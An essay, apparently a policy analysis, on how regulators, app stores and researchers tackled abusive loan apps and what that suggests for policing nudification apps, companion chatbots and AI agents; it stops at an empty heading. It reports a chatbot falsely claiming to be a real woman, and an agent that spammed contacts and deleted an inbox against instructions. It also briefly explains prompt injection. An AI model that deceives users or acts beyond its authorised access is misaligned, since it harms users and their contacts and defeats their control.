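# Policing Harmful AI Applications: Lessons from the Crackdowns on Predatory Loan Apps

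## How abusive loan apps worked and which AI applications resemble them

An abusive loan app is an app that offers small, short, costly loans and collects them by harassment, usually with data copied from the borrower's phone. From about 2019, such apps spread through India, Nigeria, Kenya, the Philippines, Indonesia and other countries where smartphones had become common but many people still could not get a bank loan. The Reserve Bank of India's *Report of the Working Group on Digital Lending* (2021) counted about 1,100 loan apps available to Indian Android users in early 2021 and classed about 600 of them as illegal. Regulators, app stores and payment companies have been trying to shut down the abusive ones ever since. Governments are now starting to use many of the same tools against harmful AI applications. How well those tools work on AI depends on how the loan apps caused harm and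 which AI applications cause harm in a similar way.

### One loan, from advert to threats

The Hindu's *Despite warnings, people still fall prey to loan app scams* outlines the case of Sudha (not her real name), a 40-year-old Indian woman who borrowed Rs 60,000 from three loan apps to cover emergency expenses, including her children's school fees. Other borrowers' accounts describe more of the process.

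The cycle begins with an advert. The central bank's working group found that most loan apps relied on bulk text messages, and that some placed adverts against people's web searches to reach them when they were most desperate. Bhumana Prasad, a housekeeper who lost his job in India's coronavirus lockdown, borrowed his first Rs 3,000 after an instant offer appeared on his phone, according to the Oman Observer's *Indian lending apps force tough choice*. By 2026 Indian investigators were also pointing to Facebook, Instagram and messaging channels, according to the Indian news magazine The Week.

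Next the borrower installs the app, either from an official store or by sideloading, which means installing it from a file or link outside the store. The app then asks for permissions, the Android settings that an app must declare, and often ask for, before it can read data such as contacts or photos. *The Cost of Convenience* (Akanji, Egele and Stringhini, 2026) found that some loan apps ask for contacts, call logs and text messages as soon as they open, while others wait until the borrower has registered. It also notes that a lender needs little more than a phone number and an identity document. Estimates of how many apps asked for more vary widely. A January 2021 Reuters investigation, published by NDTV, reviewed 50 popular Indian loan apps and found that nearly all of them required access to contacts. The central bank's working group put the share at about 21%. The two probably looked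 at different parts of the market, and the popular apps are the ones most borrowers encountered.

Ramesh, Wang and colleagues (2022) interviewed 29 low- and middle-income Indian users of instant loan apps for *How Platform-User Power Relations Shape Algorithmic Accountability*. Several felt uneasy about handing over their data, but all had either granted the permissions the apps asked for or were willing to. Some thought only a person who meant to cheat would refuse. One woman compared sharing her data to pledging gold for a gold loan: "digitally we have to pledge all our information."

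The money then arrives within minutes, minus a fee. Sudha received about Rs 48,000 of her Rs 60,000, and the apps wanted repayment in a week. The real price of a loan like this is the extra money the borrower must return, divided by the money that actually arrived. Had she returned exactly Rs 60,000 on the due date, the sum would be:

(60,000 − 48,000) ÷ 48,000 = 25% a week

That is before any interest. Sudha's deduction was not unusual. Borrowers interviewed by Ramesh and colleagues often had 20 to 25% deducted at payout, and Reuters found fees of up to Rs 2,000 on loans of less than Rs 10,000. With the other charges added, Reuters put the cost of some loans as high as 60% a week. Indian banks, according to Reuters, typically charge 10 to 20% a year on personal loans, and 20% a year is about 0.4% a week.

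Deducting the fee upfront also makes the loan look cheaper than it is. One borrower, Patel, asked an app for Rs 500, received Rs 350 and owed Rs 650 after 15 days. Article 14's *Blackmail, Harassment & Threats* gives his rate as 60% a month, which is correct for the nominal Rs 500. But he paid Rs 300 on the Rs 350 he received, which is about 86% in 15 days, or 40% a week. Patel repaid that loan on time. He then took out another while he had no job, this time for Rs 5,000, with Rs 6,500 due in 15 days.

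Sudha's trouble started on the morning of the sixth day, before the week was up, with a stream of WhatsApp calls and messages. She made part payments through links that the apps sent her, but nobody credited them to her account, and the debt kept growing. Many borrowers in this position take a loan from another app to pay off the first. A man from Pune whom the BBC calls Raj told its reporters that he ended up owing more than $6,000 across 33 apps (*India's loan scams leave victims scared for their lives*). Some apps encouraged this by "unlocking" a higher credit limit as each repayment date approached.

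Then the collectors turn to the borrower's contacts. One scammer told the BBC that collectors first harass borrowers, then threaten them, then blackmail them with data from their phones. Ramesh and colleagues found that some lenders searched the contact list for names that suggested a close relative, and sometimes guessed wrong. One of their interviewees lost friends and then his job after collectors sent his photo and details of his debt to people he knew, and he tried to kill himself. Collectors used such methods over debts as small as Rs 2,000. *(Mis-)Informed Consent* (2026), a paper on apps that prey on people with limited literacy, cites similar abuse in Kenya, where Munyendo and colleagues found that contacting a defaulter's contacts without consent was the most common way predatory finance apps abused their permissions.

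### Deaths, and harm to people who never borrowed

Families and police have linked suicides to this treatment. Sandeep Korgaonkar, 38, died in May 2022. His brother told the BBC that Korgaonkar had never taken a loan and had only downloaded an app. Agents told his colleagues that he had bad debts, sent faked nude images of him to 50 of them, and continued after he went to the police. Police later arrested a debt collector on a charge of abetting his suicide. Newslaundry (2022) found that police had made no arrests in most of the other cases it looked into.

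In Andhra Pradesh, a 27-year-old fisherman borrowed Rs 2,000 when bad weather kept him ashore. He repaid the principal, police said, but the harassment continued and extended to his family and friends. The blackmail allegedly included a faked nude photo of his wife, whom he had married 47 days before his death, the Deccan Herald reported. In Kerala in 2026, police opened a case against a loan app called InstaPay after the death of Nithin Raj, a first-year dental student. Akanji and colleagues also cite reports of suicides among users in Pakistan and the Philippines. These accounts come mostly from relatives and the police, and a suicide rarely has a single cause, so they can't establish how many deaths the apps caused, but the methods they describe are very similar.

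Many of the people who report such harassment to the police are young men. *Cyberabad Cracks Down on Loan App Frauds* (Desai, 2026) reports that police in Cyberabad, on the edge of Hyderabad, have registered 661 cases since 2022. The victims were male in 506 cases and female in 155, and 308 of them were between 26 and 35. But the people in borrowers' phone books had not agreed to anything, so the loan apps fit awkwardly under consumer protection, which mostly assumes that the injured person is the customer.

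### Who an enforcer can act on

The company or gang that runs the app (the operator) relies on several other businesses for every loan, and most of them have an address, a licence or a reputation to protect.

| Party | What it contributes | What gives an enforcer a hold on it |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Runs the app, sets the terms, keeps the copied data, directs the recovery agents | Criminal law, if police can find it |
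| Licensed lender | Supplies the money, or lets the operator use its name | The regulator that authorised it can withdraw the licence |
| App store | Puts the app within reach of millions of phones | It can refuse or remove the app |
| Advertiser | Carries the offer to people who need cash | It can reject the advert and may know who paid for it |
| Payment gateway | Moves money between the borrowers and the operator | It can close the operator's account |
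| Phone company | Carries the bulk texts and the threatening calls, and sells the SIM cards | It has a duty to check who buys a SIM card |

A licensed lender here means a bank or finance company that a regulator has authorised to lend, whether or not it runs the app. The central bank's working group worried that some dormant lenders were renting out their licences. The app store matters most in India, where more than 98% of smartphones run Google's Android.

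Operators are the obvious target for enforcers but the hardest to reach. An Indian police inspector told the BBC that the apps often ran on servers in China while the scammers were usually in India. A scammer told the BBC that he and his colleagues used false papers to get phone numbers, had more than ten numbers each for threatening people, and could work from anywhere with a laptop. So enforcers have often gone after other parties. They have ordered takedowns, which remove an app from a store or block a site, and published registers, which are public lists of the companies or apps that a regulator has approved. Operators have responded with clones, which are near-identical apps under new names. Displacement occurs when a takedown only moves the business to another name, channel or country, and much of the disagreement over whether the crackdowns worked is about how much displacement there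 was.

### Why the software looked harmless

In 2022 Saikat Mitra, Google's head of trust and safety for the Asia-Pacific region, explained to an Indian journalist why Google had struggled with loan apps. Google checks each uploaded app's content and looks for technical faults. But with loan apps, he said, "the criminal activities are happening outside of the apps", and an app could look perfect and still endanger its users (Lele, *Google removes over 2,000 personal loan apps since Jan on safety concerns*).

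The steps of the loan largely support his view. A reviewer who opens the app sees a form, a request for some permissions and a loan offer. The app may need the camera for a legitimate identity check and the borrower's location for a legitimate fraud check, as the central bank's working group accepted. The displayed terms may be false. Reuters identified apps with nearly 12 million combined downloads whose store listings promised at least three months to repay, but borrowers' screenshots showed that loans were often due in seven to 15 days. The threats come days later from a stranger's phone, using a contact list that the operator has already copied and still has after the borrower deletes the app.

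Mitra's account is rather lenient toward Google. The harassment happens outside the app, but the app itself copies the contacts, and anyone who runs it on a test phone can watch for that. Akanji and colleagues did so and found 37 apps that sent sensitive data as soon as they launched, before the user had registered. Reviewers could therefore have seen apps taking the data used for harassment, even where they could not see the harassment itself.

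Borrowers did not always report the abuse either. The people Ramesh and colleagues interviewed were often grateful to the apps, and several likened them to a friend in need. When things went wrong, they tended to blame themselves. Others kept quiet from shame or fear, as the scammer in the BBC's reporting knew.

### Three kinds of harmful AI application

AI applications can do harm in very different ways, so a crackdown that works against one kind may be useless against another. Regulators can usefully distinguish applications whose purpose is unlawful, lawful products that may harm people when used, and AI agents that misuse the access their users gave them.

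Nudification apps use AI to make fake nude images of real people, which is unlawful in a growing number of places. Since 2 December 2026 the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that generate sexually explicit images of people without their consent, including nudification apps, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis and Shultz, 2026) found that most of the biggest nudification sites were still reachable from at least two EU countries on the day the ban began. Mainstream app stores have also carried such apps. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog, found 55 apps on Google Play and 47 in Apple's store that could easily make sexualised images of women without their consent, though both companies' rules forbid it (Campaign for Accountability, *TTP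 Report*, 2026). Those apps had taken more than $117 million in revenue, of which the stores kept a share, according to Engadget's *Apple and Google reportedly still offer dozens of AI 'nudify' apps*.

Nudification apps closely resemble loan apps, and the two trades sometimes overlap. In The Dial's *The Dark World of Deepfaked Debt*, a borrower named Hariharan recounts that he let a loan app photograph his face to secure a loan, and that recovery agents pasted his face into a sexual image and sent it to his wife, colleagues and friends. Like loan apps, nudification apps depend on app stores and payments, and they harm people who never installed them. Unlike loan apps, they don't look harmless. Making the image is the offence, and a reviewer can see it by trying the app on a test photo, so Mitra's excuse does not apply. They also don't need phone permissions, since one photo from a social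 media page is enough. General image tools are harder cases because undressing people is only one of many things they can do.

Nudification apps, like most AI applications, usually run on a model that somebody else built. When the model runs on its provider's system, which the app often reaches over the internet for a fee, the provider plays roughly the same role as the licensed lender did for loan apps, as a supplier that can cut the app off. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the maker's servers, so in that case there is no such supplier to approach.

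Companion chatbots are designed to act as a friend, partner or confidant. They are lawful, many users enjoy them, and any harm builds up in conversation over weeks or months. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI in a Florida federal court, alleging that her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had become intensely attached to one of its chatbots before he died by suicide earlier that year. It is hard to prove that a product caused a particular death, and harder still to detect that danger in advance by inspecting the software.

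Like loan apps, companion chatbots draw in people at a low moment and win their trust. The Indian interviews suggest that users who regard an app as a friend rarely complain about it. But a companion chatbot does not need a contact list, and it has no recovery agents with a reason to frighten anyone. Mitra opposed an outright ban on loan apps, arguing that there were dozens of good ones for every bad one. Whether or not his ratio is right, regulators face the same kind of choice with chatbots, probably with less evidence about which ones are bad.

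AI agents are systems that take actions, such as sending messages or making payments, with access that their user has granted. At the end of January 2026, Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, set up OpenClaw, a free, open-source assistant that anyone can install and modify. After he gave it access to iMessage, it sent more than 500 messages to him and his wife and spammed other people in his contacts, according to *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents* (2026), a Bloomberg story published by The Star. Another user told OpenClaw to confirm before acting, but it deleted her inbox, according to a post that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his weblog (2026). She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer.

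Boyd's case resembles the loan apps' method without the malice. The user grants broad access for an ordinary reason, the software uses it in a way he did not expect, and his contacts get the messages. Removing that access would leave the agent with little use. One expert told Fortune (2026) that more access makes these systems "more fun and interesting" and also more dangerous. Strangers can also hide commands in the web pages and emails that agents read, which security researchers call prompt injection. Kasimir Schulz of the security firm HiddenLayer told Bloomberg that OpenClaw combined the risks of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with the outside world. An attacker who gained control of such an agent could do much of what a loan app's operator could.

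Open-source AI agents can operate without most of the parties that kept loan apps running. A user can download an agent directly rather than through an app store, there is no loan to repay through a payment gateway, and nobody profits when the agent goes wrong. Peter Steinberger, who developed one such agent, told Bloomberg that the project was unfinished and meant for "tech savvy people", and that the main security breaches came from users who had not read the guidelines.

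## Learning which apps do harm

An enforcer needs the name of an app before acting against it. Regulators mostly learned which loan apps were abusive from borrowers, journalists, police officers and security companies, who each saw a different part of the trade.

### How the Philippines chose its first targets

The Philippine data protection regulator made unusually systematic use of complaints. Between July 2018 and July 2019 it received 689 formal complaints against online lending apps, about 55% of everything filed with it, according to the National Privacy Commission's *Online lending execs face jail terms for data privacy violations*. Three lenders, Fast Cash (166 complaints), Unipeso (138) and Fynamics (133), accounted for 63% of the total. *Press Statement of Privacy Commissioner Raymund E. Liboro* gives a larger total of 921 complaints, with three apps making up 61%.

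Liboro said the complaints reported "essentially the same facts". The apps used people's contact lists without consent, told third parties false or unwarranted things about borrowers, and threatened them. Because the complaints were so similar, the National Privacy Commission could investigate a common business practice instead of hundreds of separate disputes. It set up a task force, which concentrated on the three lenders. The commission said in a later decision the task force's technical report had found that Fynamics' app could read the complainants' contact lists. The commission had used the complaints to decide whom to investigate, and the technical report gave it evidence that did not depend on the word of people who owed the lender money.

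Most of the people who contacted the commission never filed a formal complaint. It received about 2,666 similar messages by email and social media, almost four for every formal complaint, and took them into account when it opened its own investigation. The number of complaints also depended on how many people knew where to complain. The commission received 23 in January 2019, more after it went public in May, and over 300 in September. The National Privacy Commission explained in *Following NPC stop processing order on 26 online lenders, drop in complaints* that many victims had not known they could ask for its help. A rising count can therefore mean that more people know about the regulator, which is one reason to be careful about using complaint totals to measure success.

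Ranking apps by complaints also favours finding the big ones. A mildly abusive app with a million users may attract more complaints than a vicious one with 5,000, and an operator who spreads the business over a dozen small apps may never reach the top of the list. After the first three lenders, the commission summoned the operators of 67 more apps through notices in three newspapers, because it knew only the apps' web addresses and developer names and had no company names or business addresses (the National Privacy Commission's *NPC Summons 67 more online lenders*). The commission listed Peso.ph, Pesos ph and Pesos.ph separately, and the complaints could not show whether they were clones or rivals. When nobody appeared for 26 of the 67, the commission banned those apps from processing personal data (the National Privacy Commission's *NPC shuts down 26 online lending companies*, 2019).

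Police can sometimes get round this problem through arrests. Gadgets 360 reported that Hyderabad's police sent Google a list of 286 apps they had identified this way. An arrest can expose all the apps an operator runs, including those no victim has reported, but it usually comes after many people have suffered.

India's central bank had a complaints portal too, which received 2,562 complaints about lending apps between January 2020 and March 2021, according to Inc42's *RBI Spots 600 Illegal Lending Apps Out Of 1,100 Available*. The bank's working group also searched 81 app stores over two months for phrases such as "instant loan" and "quick loan" and counted about 1,100 apps, The Hindu reported. A search like this finds apps too new or obscure to have drawn complaints, but it can't show which of them harass people.

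### What borrowers wrote in the app stores

Many borrowers who never wrote to a regulator left a review under the app. Akgul, Peddinti and colleagues (2024), in *A Decade of Privacy-Relevant Android App Reviews*, searched about two billion Google Play reviews from 2013 to early 2023. They trained a language model on 4,300 reviews labelled by privacy experts, then used it to find reviews about privacy. In tests, 87% of the reviews it picked were about privacy, and it found 86% of the privacy reviews. It identified 12.3 million reviews in all, which other models sorted into themes.

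Two of the fastest-growing themes were requests to delete data, with 893,000 reviews, and complaints of data theft, with 450,000. Indonesia supplied 40% of the reviews in these two themes, and 44% of Indonesia's reviews in them, or roughly 236,000, were about loan apps. No other type of app accounted for as much as 0.8%. Many of the loan app reviews came from rejected applicants who wanted their identity documents back. One Indonesian reviewer had received no money but was being threatened with calls to every contact.

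*Desperate Times Call for Desperate Measures*, by Munyendo, Acar and Aviv, had already found similar abuse through interviews with loan app users in Kenya. The review study also found it in India, Mexico and Thailand. Few such reviews came from Kenya, perhaps because it is smaller or because fewer Kenyans write reviews, so a regulator who relied on reviews alone might have concluded that Kenya had little to worry about.

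These findings weaken the defence by Google's Saikat Mitra that the crimes happened outside the apps, because borrowers were describing those crimes in Google's own store. The researchers, several of whom worked at Google, got the reviews directly from the Google Play team, and the data never left the company's premises. Perhaps nobody had run this analysis while the harassment was at its worst, but Google was better placed to do so than any regulator.

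Reviews still need careful reading. The Slovak security firm ESET warns that operators fake positive reviews or extort them from earlier victims, so an app's average score may be a poor guide. Some negative reviews don't report abuse, such as one from a man who complained that he had waited four days for a loan he needed for medicine. New clones have few reviews, and Akgul and colleagues left out apps with fewer than 10,000 installs or 1,000 reviews. A sideloaded app may have no reviews.

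Journalists, unlike people reading app reviews, could phone borrowers, look at their screenshots and ask lenders to respond. Reuters examined 50 apps and found that at least 10 broke Google's rules on repayment periods, according to its report on the site of WDEZ, an American radio station. Google then said it had reviewed hundreds of Indian loan apps after users and government agencies flagged them, but did not say how many it had removed. However, the 50 apps Reuters examined were less than 5% of the number the central bank's group found. Borrowers and lenders could also disagree about what had happened. Mahesh Dommati, a tech worker in Hyderabad who lost his job in the lockdown, told Reuters that agents for an app called Slice had repeatedly phoned his family and friends to demand repayment of Rs 6,000. Slice denied harassing anyone, NDTV reported.

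### What the security firms found

Two security companies searched more widely. ESET used the apps' code, users' reviews and telemetry, the detection records that its software sends back from customers' phones. Lookout (2022), an American firm, monitored the network traffic that apps sent and found many of them copying contact lists as soon as the user granted permission. It also compared the terms in each store listing with the terms that reviewers, social media posts and journalists described.

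| Search | Apps found | Google Play downloads | Average per Android app |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESET, early 2022 | More than 20 on Google Play | More than 9 million | About 450,000 |
| Lookout, November 2022 | 251 on Google Play, 35 in Apple's store | More than 15 million | About 60,000 |
| ESET, 2023 | 18 on Google Play | More than 12 million | About 670,000 |

The averages in the last column, calculated from the totals, suggest that the two firms were looking at different parts of the market. ESET found a few very popular apps, while Lookout found many less popular ones. Some apps may appear in both firms' lists for 2022, so adding the totals could count them twice. Lookout also found that the apps shared code only within small groups, which pointed to dozens of independent operators rather than one or two large gangs. Complaints could not easily have shown this.

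Download counts are a poor guide to the number of victims. They overstate it because one desperate borrower, like Raj from Pune, may install dozens of apps, and because some people install an app and never borrow, or repay without trouble. They also miss victims among the hundreds of contacts a borrower's phone may hold, who never downloaded anything. ESET's totals leave out downloads from scam websites and unofficial stores, which also offered all the apps it described in 2023. Download counts are more useful for deciding which app to investigate first.

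Both firms sell security software, so they have some interest in finding a large threat, but Google's response supports their findings. It removed 17 of the 18 apps that ESET reported in 2023, and the developers of the last one changed its permissions and functions until ESET no longer flagged it. Lookout also acknowledged that scanning has limits. The store listings it saw complied with the stores' rules, and the code was "not obviously malicious" by itself, so it needed borrowers' accounts to recognize the harm. Once rules are precise enough to test against, researchers can test the code more strictly, as Akanji and colleagues did with 434 apps.

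### Why AI harms have fewer witnesses

Loan apps left witnesses because collectors pressured borrowers by contacting other people. When Susan Njeri, a Kenyan accountant, took a two-week loan of 2,300 shillings, the lender called her boss and asked him to remind her to pay, according to Context. Sandeep Korgaonkar's harassers contacted dozens of his colleagues. Each of these people had a message or a missed call on their phone, and less reason than the borrower to feel ashamed of reporting it.

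A companion chatbot's messages go to one person, who may be a child, enjoy the messages or believe them. In 2025 Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old from New Jersey who had trouble focusing after a stroke, was fatally injured on his way to meet a chatbot that he took for a real woman. The chatbot had repeatedly told him it was real and had given him a false address, according to Scott and Gillibrand (2026) in *Letter to FTC re AI Chatbots*. No one who might have stopped him was part of the conversation. In *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*, Brinsa recounts that another chatbot told a researcher posing as a 12-year-old that "no one can ...". Parental alerts are supposed to warn parents of danger, but Brinsa also describes a test of ChatGPT in which two of four linked parent accounts received no warning during conversations designed to be high-risk.

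Nudification apps present a different difficulty because the user is the wrongdoer and won't complain. The victim may not know that the image exists until somebody shares it, and even then she can't tell from the picture which app made it. She can often report a classmate or a former partner, but not the software. Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, was the exception. In January 2026 users prompted it to put women in bikinis or underwear, and other people on X saw this happening. Britain's media regulator, the European Commission and California's attorney general opened investigations that month.

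AI agents are more like the loan apps, because an agent that sends messages or makes payments leaves traces with other people. Chris Boyd's contacts noticed when his assistant began spamming them. But a recipient sees only the sender's name and may not know that an agent was involved.

Reports of harm from chatbots have therefore tended to reach the authorities late and through lawyers. MLex (2026) reported that by June 2026 American families had brought at least 20 wrongful death cases against AI companies, and Florida's attorney general had sued OpenAI and its chief executive. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) reports that Italy's data protection authority fined the companion app Replika €5 million. It also mentions a 67-page complaint to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency. These cases are detailed, but there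 are too few for the Philippine method. Ranking chatbots by 20 lawsuits would mostly show which companies have the most users, or the most users whose families can find a lawyer. A regulator would do better to open an inquiry after a single well-documented death.

Public collections of AI incidents are incomplete. The best known, the AI Incident Database, gathers reports largely from the news and groups those that describe the same event. It is useful for spotting when a third chatbot has failed in the same way as two earlier ones. But it is unlikely to include cases that never reached a journalist or a court, and most private conversations never do.

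### Searching the stores for nudification apps

Searching works much better for nudification apps, which a quick test can expose. The January 2026 count of such apps came from the Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises*. Its researchers searched Apple's and Google's stores for words such as "nudify" and "undress" and tested dozens of the top results, plus dozens more apps from a list shared by the broadcaster CNBC. They asked the apps to undress AI-generated pictures of clothed women who do not exist, so the tests harmed no real person. Because 38 of the apps were in both stores, the two stores' totals come to 64 different apps.

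In April, the Tech Transparency Project tightened its method for *Dangerous by Design*. It searched seven fixed terms on newly created accounts and tested the first ten results for each. In Apple's store, 18 of the 46 apps could undress a woman, and on Google Play 20 of 49 could. The January figures counted whatever apps the researchers happened to find, but a fixed procedure gives a rate, about 40% in both stores, that anyone can measure again six months later. The researchers also recorded the search terms that the stores suggested as they typed, some of which led to more such apps.

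The method still missed a good deal. The group tested only free features, so it didn't catch some apps that charge for everything. Search terms like "nudify" also work best for finding apps that more or less advertise what they do. Researchers at Cornell and Georgetown instead tested 155 apps from one category, face-swapping, by hand. They found that 109 could produce fake nudes and another 16 refused only some attempts, according to Indicator. Those apps are marketed as a way to make friends laugh. Searching the official stores also misses harmful tools that run on websites.

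Download counts are an even worse measure of harm here than they were for loan apps. The apps in the January report had 705 million downloads in total, but that includes general video generators and face-swap tools, which many people may have used harmlessly. A single user can also harm many people, for example by making images of a whole school class.

A keyword search would do little to uncover harmful companion chatbots, since a short test can't reproduce weeks of conversation. The April searches brought up several, and the researchers tested a few of their image features but did not chat with them.

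### Asking the companies

The companies that run chatbots hold evidence that outsiders lack. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven of them to hand some of it over: Alphabet, Character Technologies (which runs Character.AI), Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It used its 6(b) power, which lets it demand information for studies that have no specific law enforcement purpose. Its questions included how the companies approve characters, make money from engagement, and look for harm before and after release (FTC, 2025). The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) gave them 45 days to answer. They also had to supply statistics on sensitive conversations with minors and examples of what their chatbots had written on sensitive topics, according to Bitdefender's *FTC Demands Answers from AI ‘Companion’ Makers on Kids’ Safety*.

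No complaint or keyword search could have produced that. But the orders went to only seven companies, two of which belong to the same group, and Replika's maker was not among them. Such studies are also slow, usually taking about five years, the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told MLex. He expected this one in 2027, partly because he had picked few firms so that the report would come out before the industry changed. Character.AI has since gone into bankruptcy.

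Ferguson said he did not want to "learn about the market through enforcement". The Philippine commission did roughly that, going public in May 2019 and ordering its three lenders to answer charges by September. Unlike Ferguson, Liboro had hundreds of people telling him the same story. Ferguson's caution is easier to defend for a lawful product whose harms are in dispute than for loan sharks, but it leaves children using the chatbots while the study goes on. In September 2026, CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reported a separate FTC investigation.

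### What a duty to report would have to cover

A legal duty to report incidents would make the FTC's one-off request permanent and extend it to smaller companies. A company that runs a chatbot would have to tell a regulator within days of learning about a death or serious injury that it had reason to connect with the product, or about sexual conversations between the chatbot and a user who was probably a child. The report would name the product and the model behind it, and describe what happened and what the company had changed. Companies that run AI agents would have to report any payment, deletion or burst of messages that the user had not authorised and that caused real loss. All reports would need to go to one regulator, because no company could see a pattern spread across five of them.

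As signed in 2025, California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, requires operators to report every year, from July 2027, how often they referred users to crisis services. These figures would be useful, but they would cover only cases in which the safeguard worked, not conversations in which a chatbot missed the danger or made it worse.

Companies may object that they already face too many rules. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, counts nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety, warns that a patchwork of laws would complicate compliance without protecting children, and prefers transparency and targeted safeguards. A single national reporting form would fit that preference fairly well. Privacy is a harder objection, because a company would have to look for harm in people's intimate conversations in order to report it. The researcher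 who posed as a 12-year-old found that Character.AI was already filtering messages automatically, and reports could leave out names and transcripts. Still, some users would say less to a chatbot if they knew the company might report them, including some who had nobody else to tell.

A company that looks hard for incidents will also find more of them, and so appear more dangerous than a rival that doesn't look. The Philippine figures rose in a similar way once people knew where to complain. Regulators would have to punish companies for concealing incidents rather than for reporting many, and run their own test conversations to check the reports.

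Such a duty would not have exposed the loan apps, because their operators were very unlikely to report themselves to the police. The same is true of nudification apps, so regulators will have to keep searching for them. The duty also would not reach an agent or an open-weight chatbot running on the user's own computer, where no company sees what happens. If such an agent misbehaves, the people in its user's contacts may again be the first to notice.

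## Writing rules that can be tested on the app itself

Complaints come only after an abusive app has hurt somebody, so regulators and Google also wrote rules about the app's access to the phone, which they could check earlier. Every Android app contains a manifest, a file that declares the permissions the app may use. An app that has not declared the contacts permission cannot open the contact list. A reviewer can read the manifest in seconds, without taking out a loan or waiting for a borrower to be threatened.

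### The ban on eight permissions

Google announced in its April 2023 policy updates that personal loan apps would no longer be allowed to read users' contacts or photos, according to PhoneArena's *Google restricts loan shark apps from preying on you or your contacts* (2023). The ban took effect on 31 May, as 9to5Google's *Google restricts loan apps on Android, banning photo and contacts access* reported. Google's *Financial Services* policy now lists eight banned permissions. Four of them give access to the phone's stored files, images and videos. The other four give an app the contact list, the phone's own number, the user's precise location and the names of all the other apps on the phone, which would show a lender how many rival loan apps a borrower was using. The ban also covers loan calculators and apps that find customers for lenders.

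Some governments had acted earlier. According to Akanji and colleagues' reading of the national rules, India, Nigeria, Pakistan and the Philippines forbid loan apps to read the contact list, even with the borrower's consent. India and Nigeria also forbid access to call logs and stored files, and Pakistan also forbids access to photos and text messages. India lets a lender use the camera, microphone and location once, with the borrower's explicit consent. Kenya forbids the use of contacts for debt collection, while Indonesia and Thailand allow access to any data if the user consents.

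A regulator can tell whether an app breaks a flat ban on accessing contacts by reading its manifest, the file that lists the permissions it requests. The manifest doesn't show why the app requests contacts, which matters under Kenya's rule, or whether it asked the user properly, as Indonesia requires. A flat ban also protects desperate borrowers better than a consent rule, since the Indians whom Ramesh and colleagues interviewed would have consented anyway.

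### How the Boston University study worked

Akanji and two colleagues at Boston University built a method called LoanWatch to test these rules on apps. In July 2025 they collected loan apps from Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, Pakistan and the Philippines. They left out India and Thailand because they found no public lists of approved apps there. Their collection contained 342 apps that a national regulator had approved and 93 that a regulator had delisted or, in Nigeria, put on a watchlist.

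The researchers began by turning each regulation into a list of permissions. Two Android security experts did this by hand, which took several hours per country. The researchers then gave the regulations to three AI models, GPT-4o Mini, Grok 3 and Claude Sonnet 4. They asked each model to pick out the forbidden kinds of data, separate outright bans from those that consent can lift, and name the matching permissions. Grok 3 missed several entries that the experts had found. The other two covered every forbidden kind of data, so the researchers merged their answers and had experts check the result. The models took less than two minutes per regulation.

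The translation was sometimes stricter than the law. Kenya's rule about debt collection became a flat ban on the contacts and call log permissions, so the Kenyan "violations" include apps that may never have used a contact to collect a debt. India's guidelines stop lenders from storing biometric data, and the models turned this into a ban on the permission for fingerprint checks. But that permission only lets an app learn whether a fingerprint matches, and the app never receives the print. The study tested no Indian apps, so the mistake did not affect its national results, but a regulator who copied the list would ban a useful security feature.

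The researchers next tested the apps without running them. They compared each app's manifest with three lists: the country's own bans, the eight permissions Google bans, and every permission banned by Google or at least one country. An app broke a rule if it declared at least one forbidden permission. They then searched the code of the flagged apps for commands that read contacts, messages or photos, and used a tool called FlowDroid to trace whether that data could reach a command that sends it over the internet.

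Finally, they ran the suspicious apps on a modified Huawei Nexus 6P, an affordable phone of the kind many borrowers use. Software on the phone recorded what each app read and where it sent the data. They opened each app, answered its permission requests and stopped before registration, because registration requires a real identity document, a local phone number and often a selfie.

### What the approved apps asked for

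| Country | Approved apps | Broke the national rules | Broke Google's loan rules | Broke at least one of the two | Broke the combined list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 52 | 0 | 26 | 26 | 27 |
| Kenya | 32 | 13 | 15 | 19 | 24 |
| Nigeria | 191 | 92 | 69 | 95 | 145 |
| Pakistan | 11 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Philippines | 56 | 27 | 28 | 29 | 46 |
| Total | 342 | 141 | 147 | 178 | 251 |

Akanji and colleagues emphasise the last column, in which 251 of the 342 approved apps, or 73%, asked for something on the combined list. The column before it, which adds up their country-by-country figures, is a better measure of rule-breaking. In that column, 178 apps, or 52%, broke a rule that applied to them. The remaining 73 of the 251 asked only for something banned in another country. The researchers told Google that 104 apps complied with the existing rules and broke only the combined list, but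 they seem to have subtracted only the apps that broke Google's rules. Of those 104 apps, 31 had broken a national rule.

Even 52% is a poor result for apps that a regulator had approved. The delisted apps did only slightly worse on national rules, with 51% breaking them compared with about 42% of the approved apps. On the combined list, the approved apps did slightly worse than the delisted ones, at 74% and 72%. The researchers concluded that regulators were not routinely checking the manifest before approving an app or renewing its approval. An app can declare a permission and never use it, perhaps because its developer copied old code, so these figures measure what the apps were able to do. Declaring a forbidden permission is still a reasonable basis for refusing approval, since a lender that doesn't need the permission loses nothing by deleting it.

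The paper's totals don't quite agree. It gives 434 apps in some places and 435 in others, and 32 or 33 approved apps for Kenya. It calculates some percentages from 342 approved apps and others from 339, so the share that broke national rules comes out as either 41.2% or 41.6%. None of this changes the findings. A larger problem is the figure of 300 million installs. The abstract attaches it to the 93 apps that Google removed after the researchers reported them, while the introduction attaches it to the larger group of apps that broke the rules. Both can't easily be right, and the introduction's version would make the removals a good deal less impressive. (The 93 removed apps are also a different group from the 93 delisted ones, despite the matching number.)

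### When call logs replace contacts

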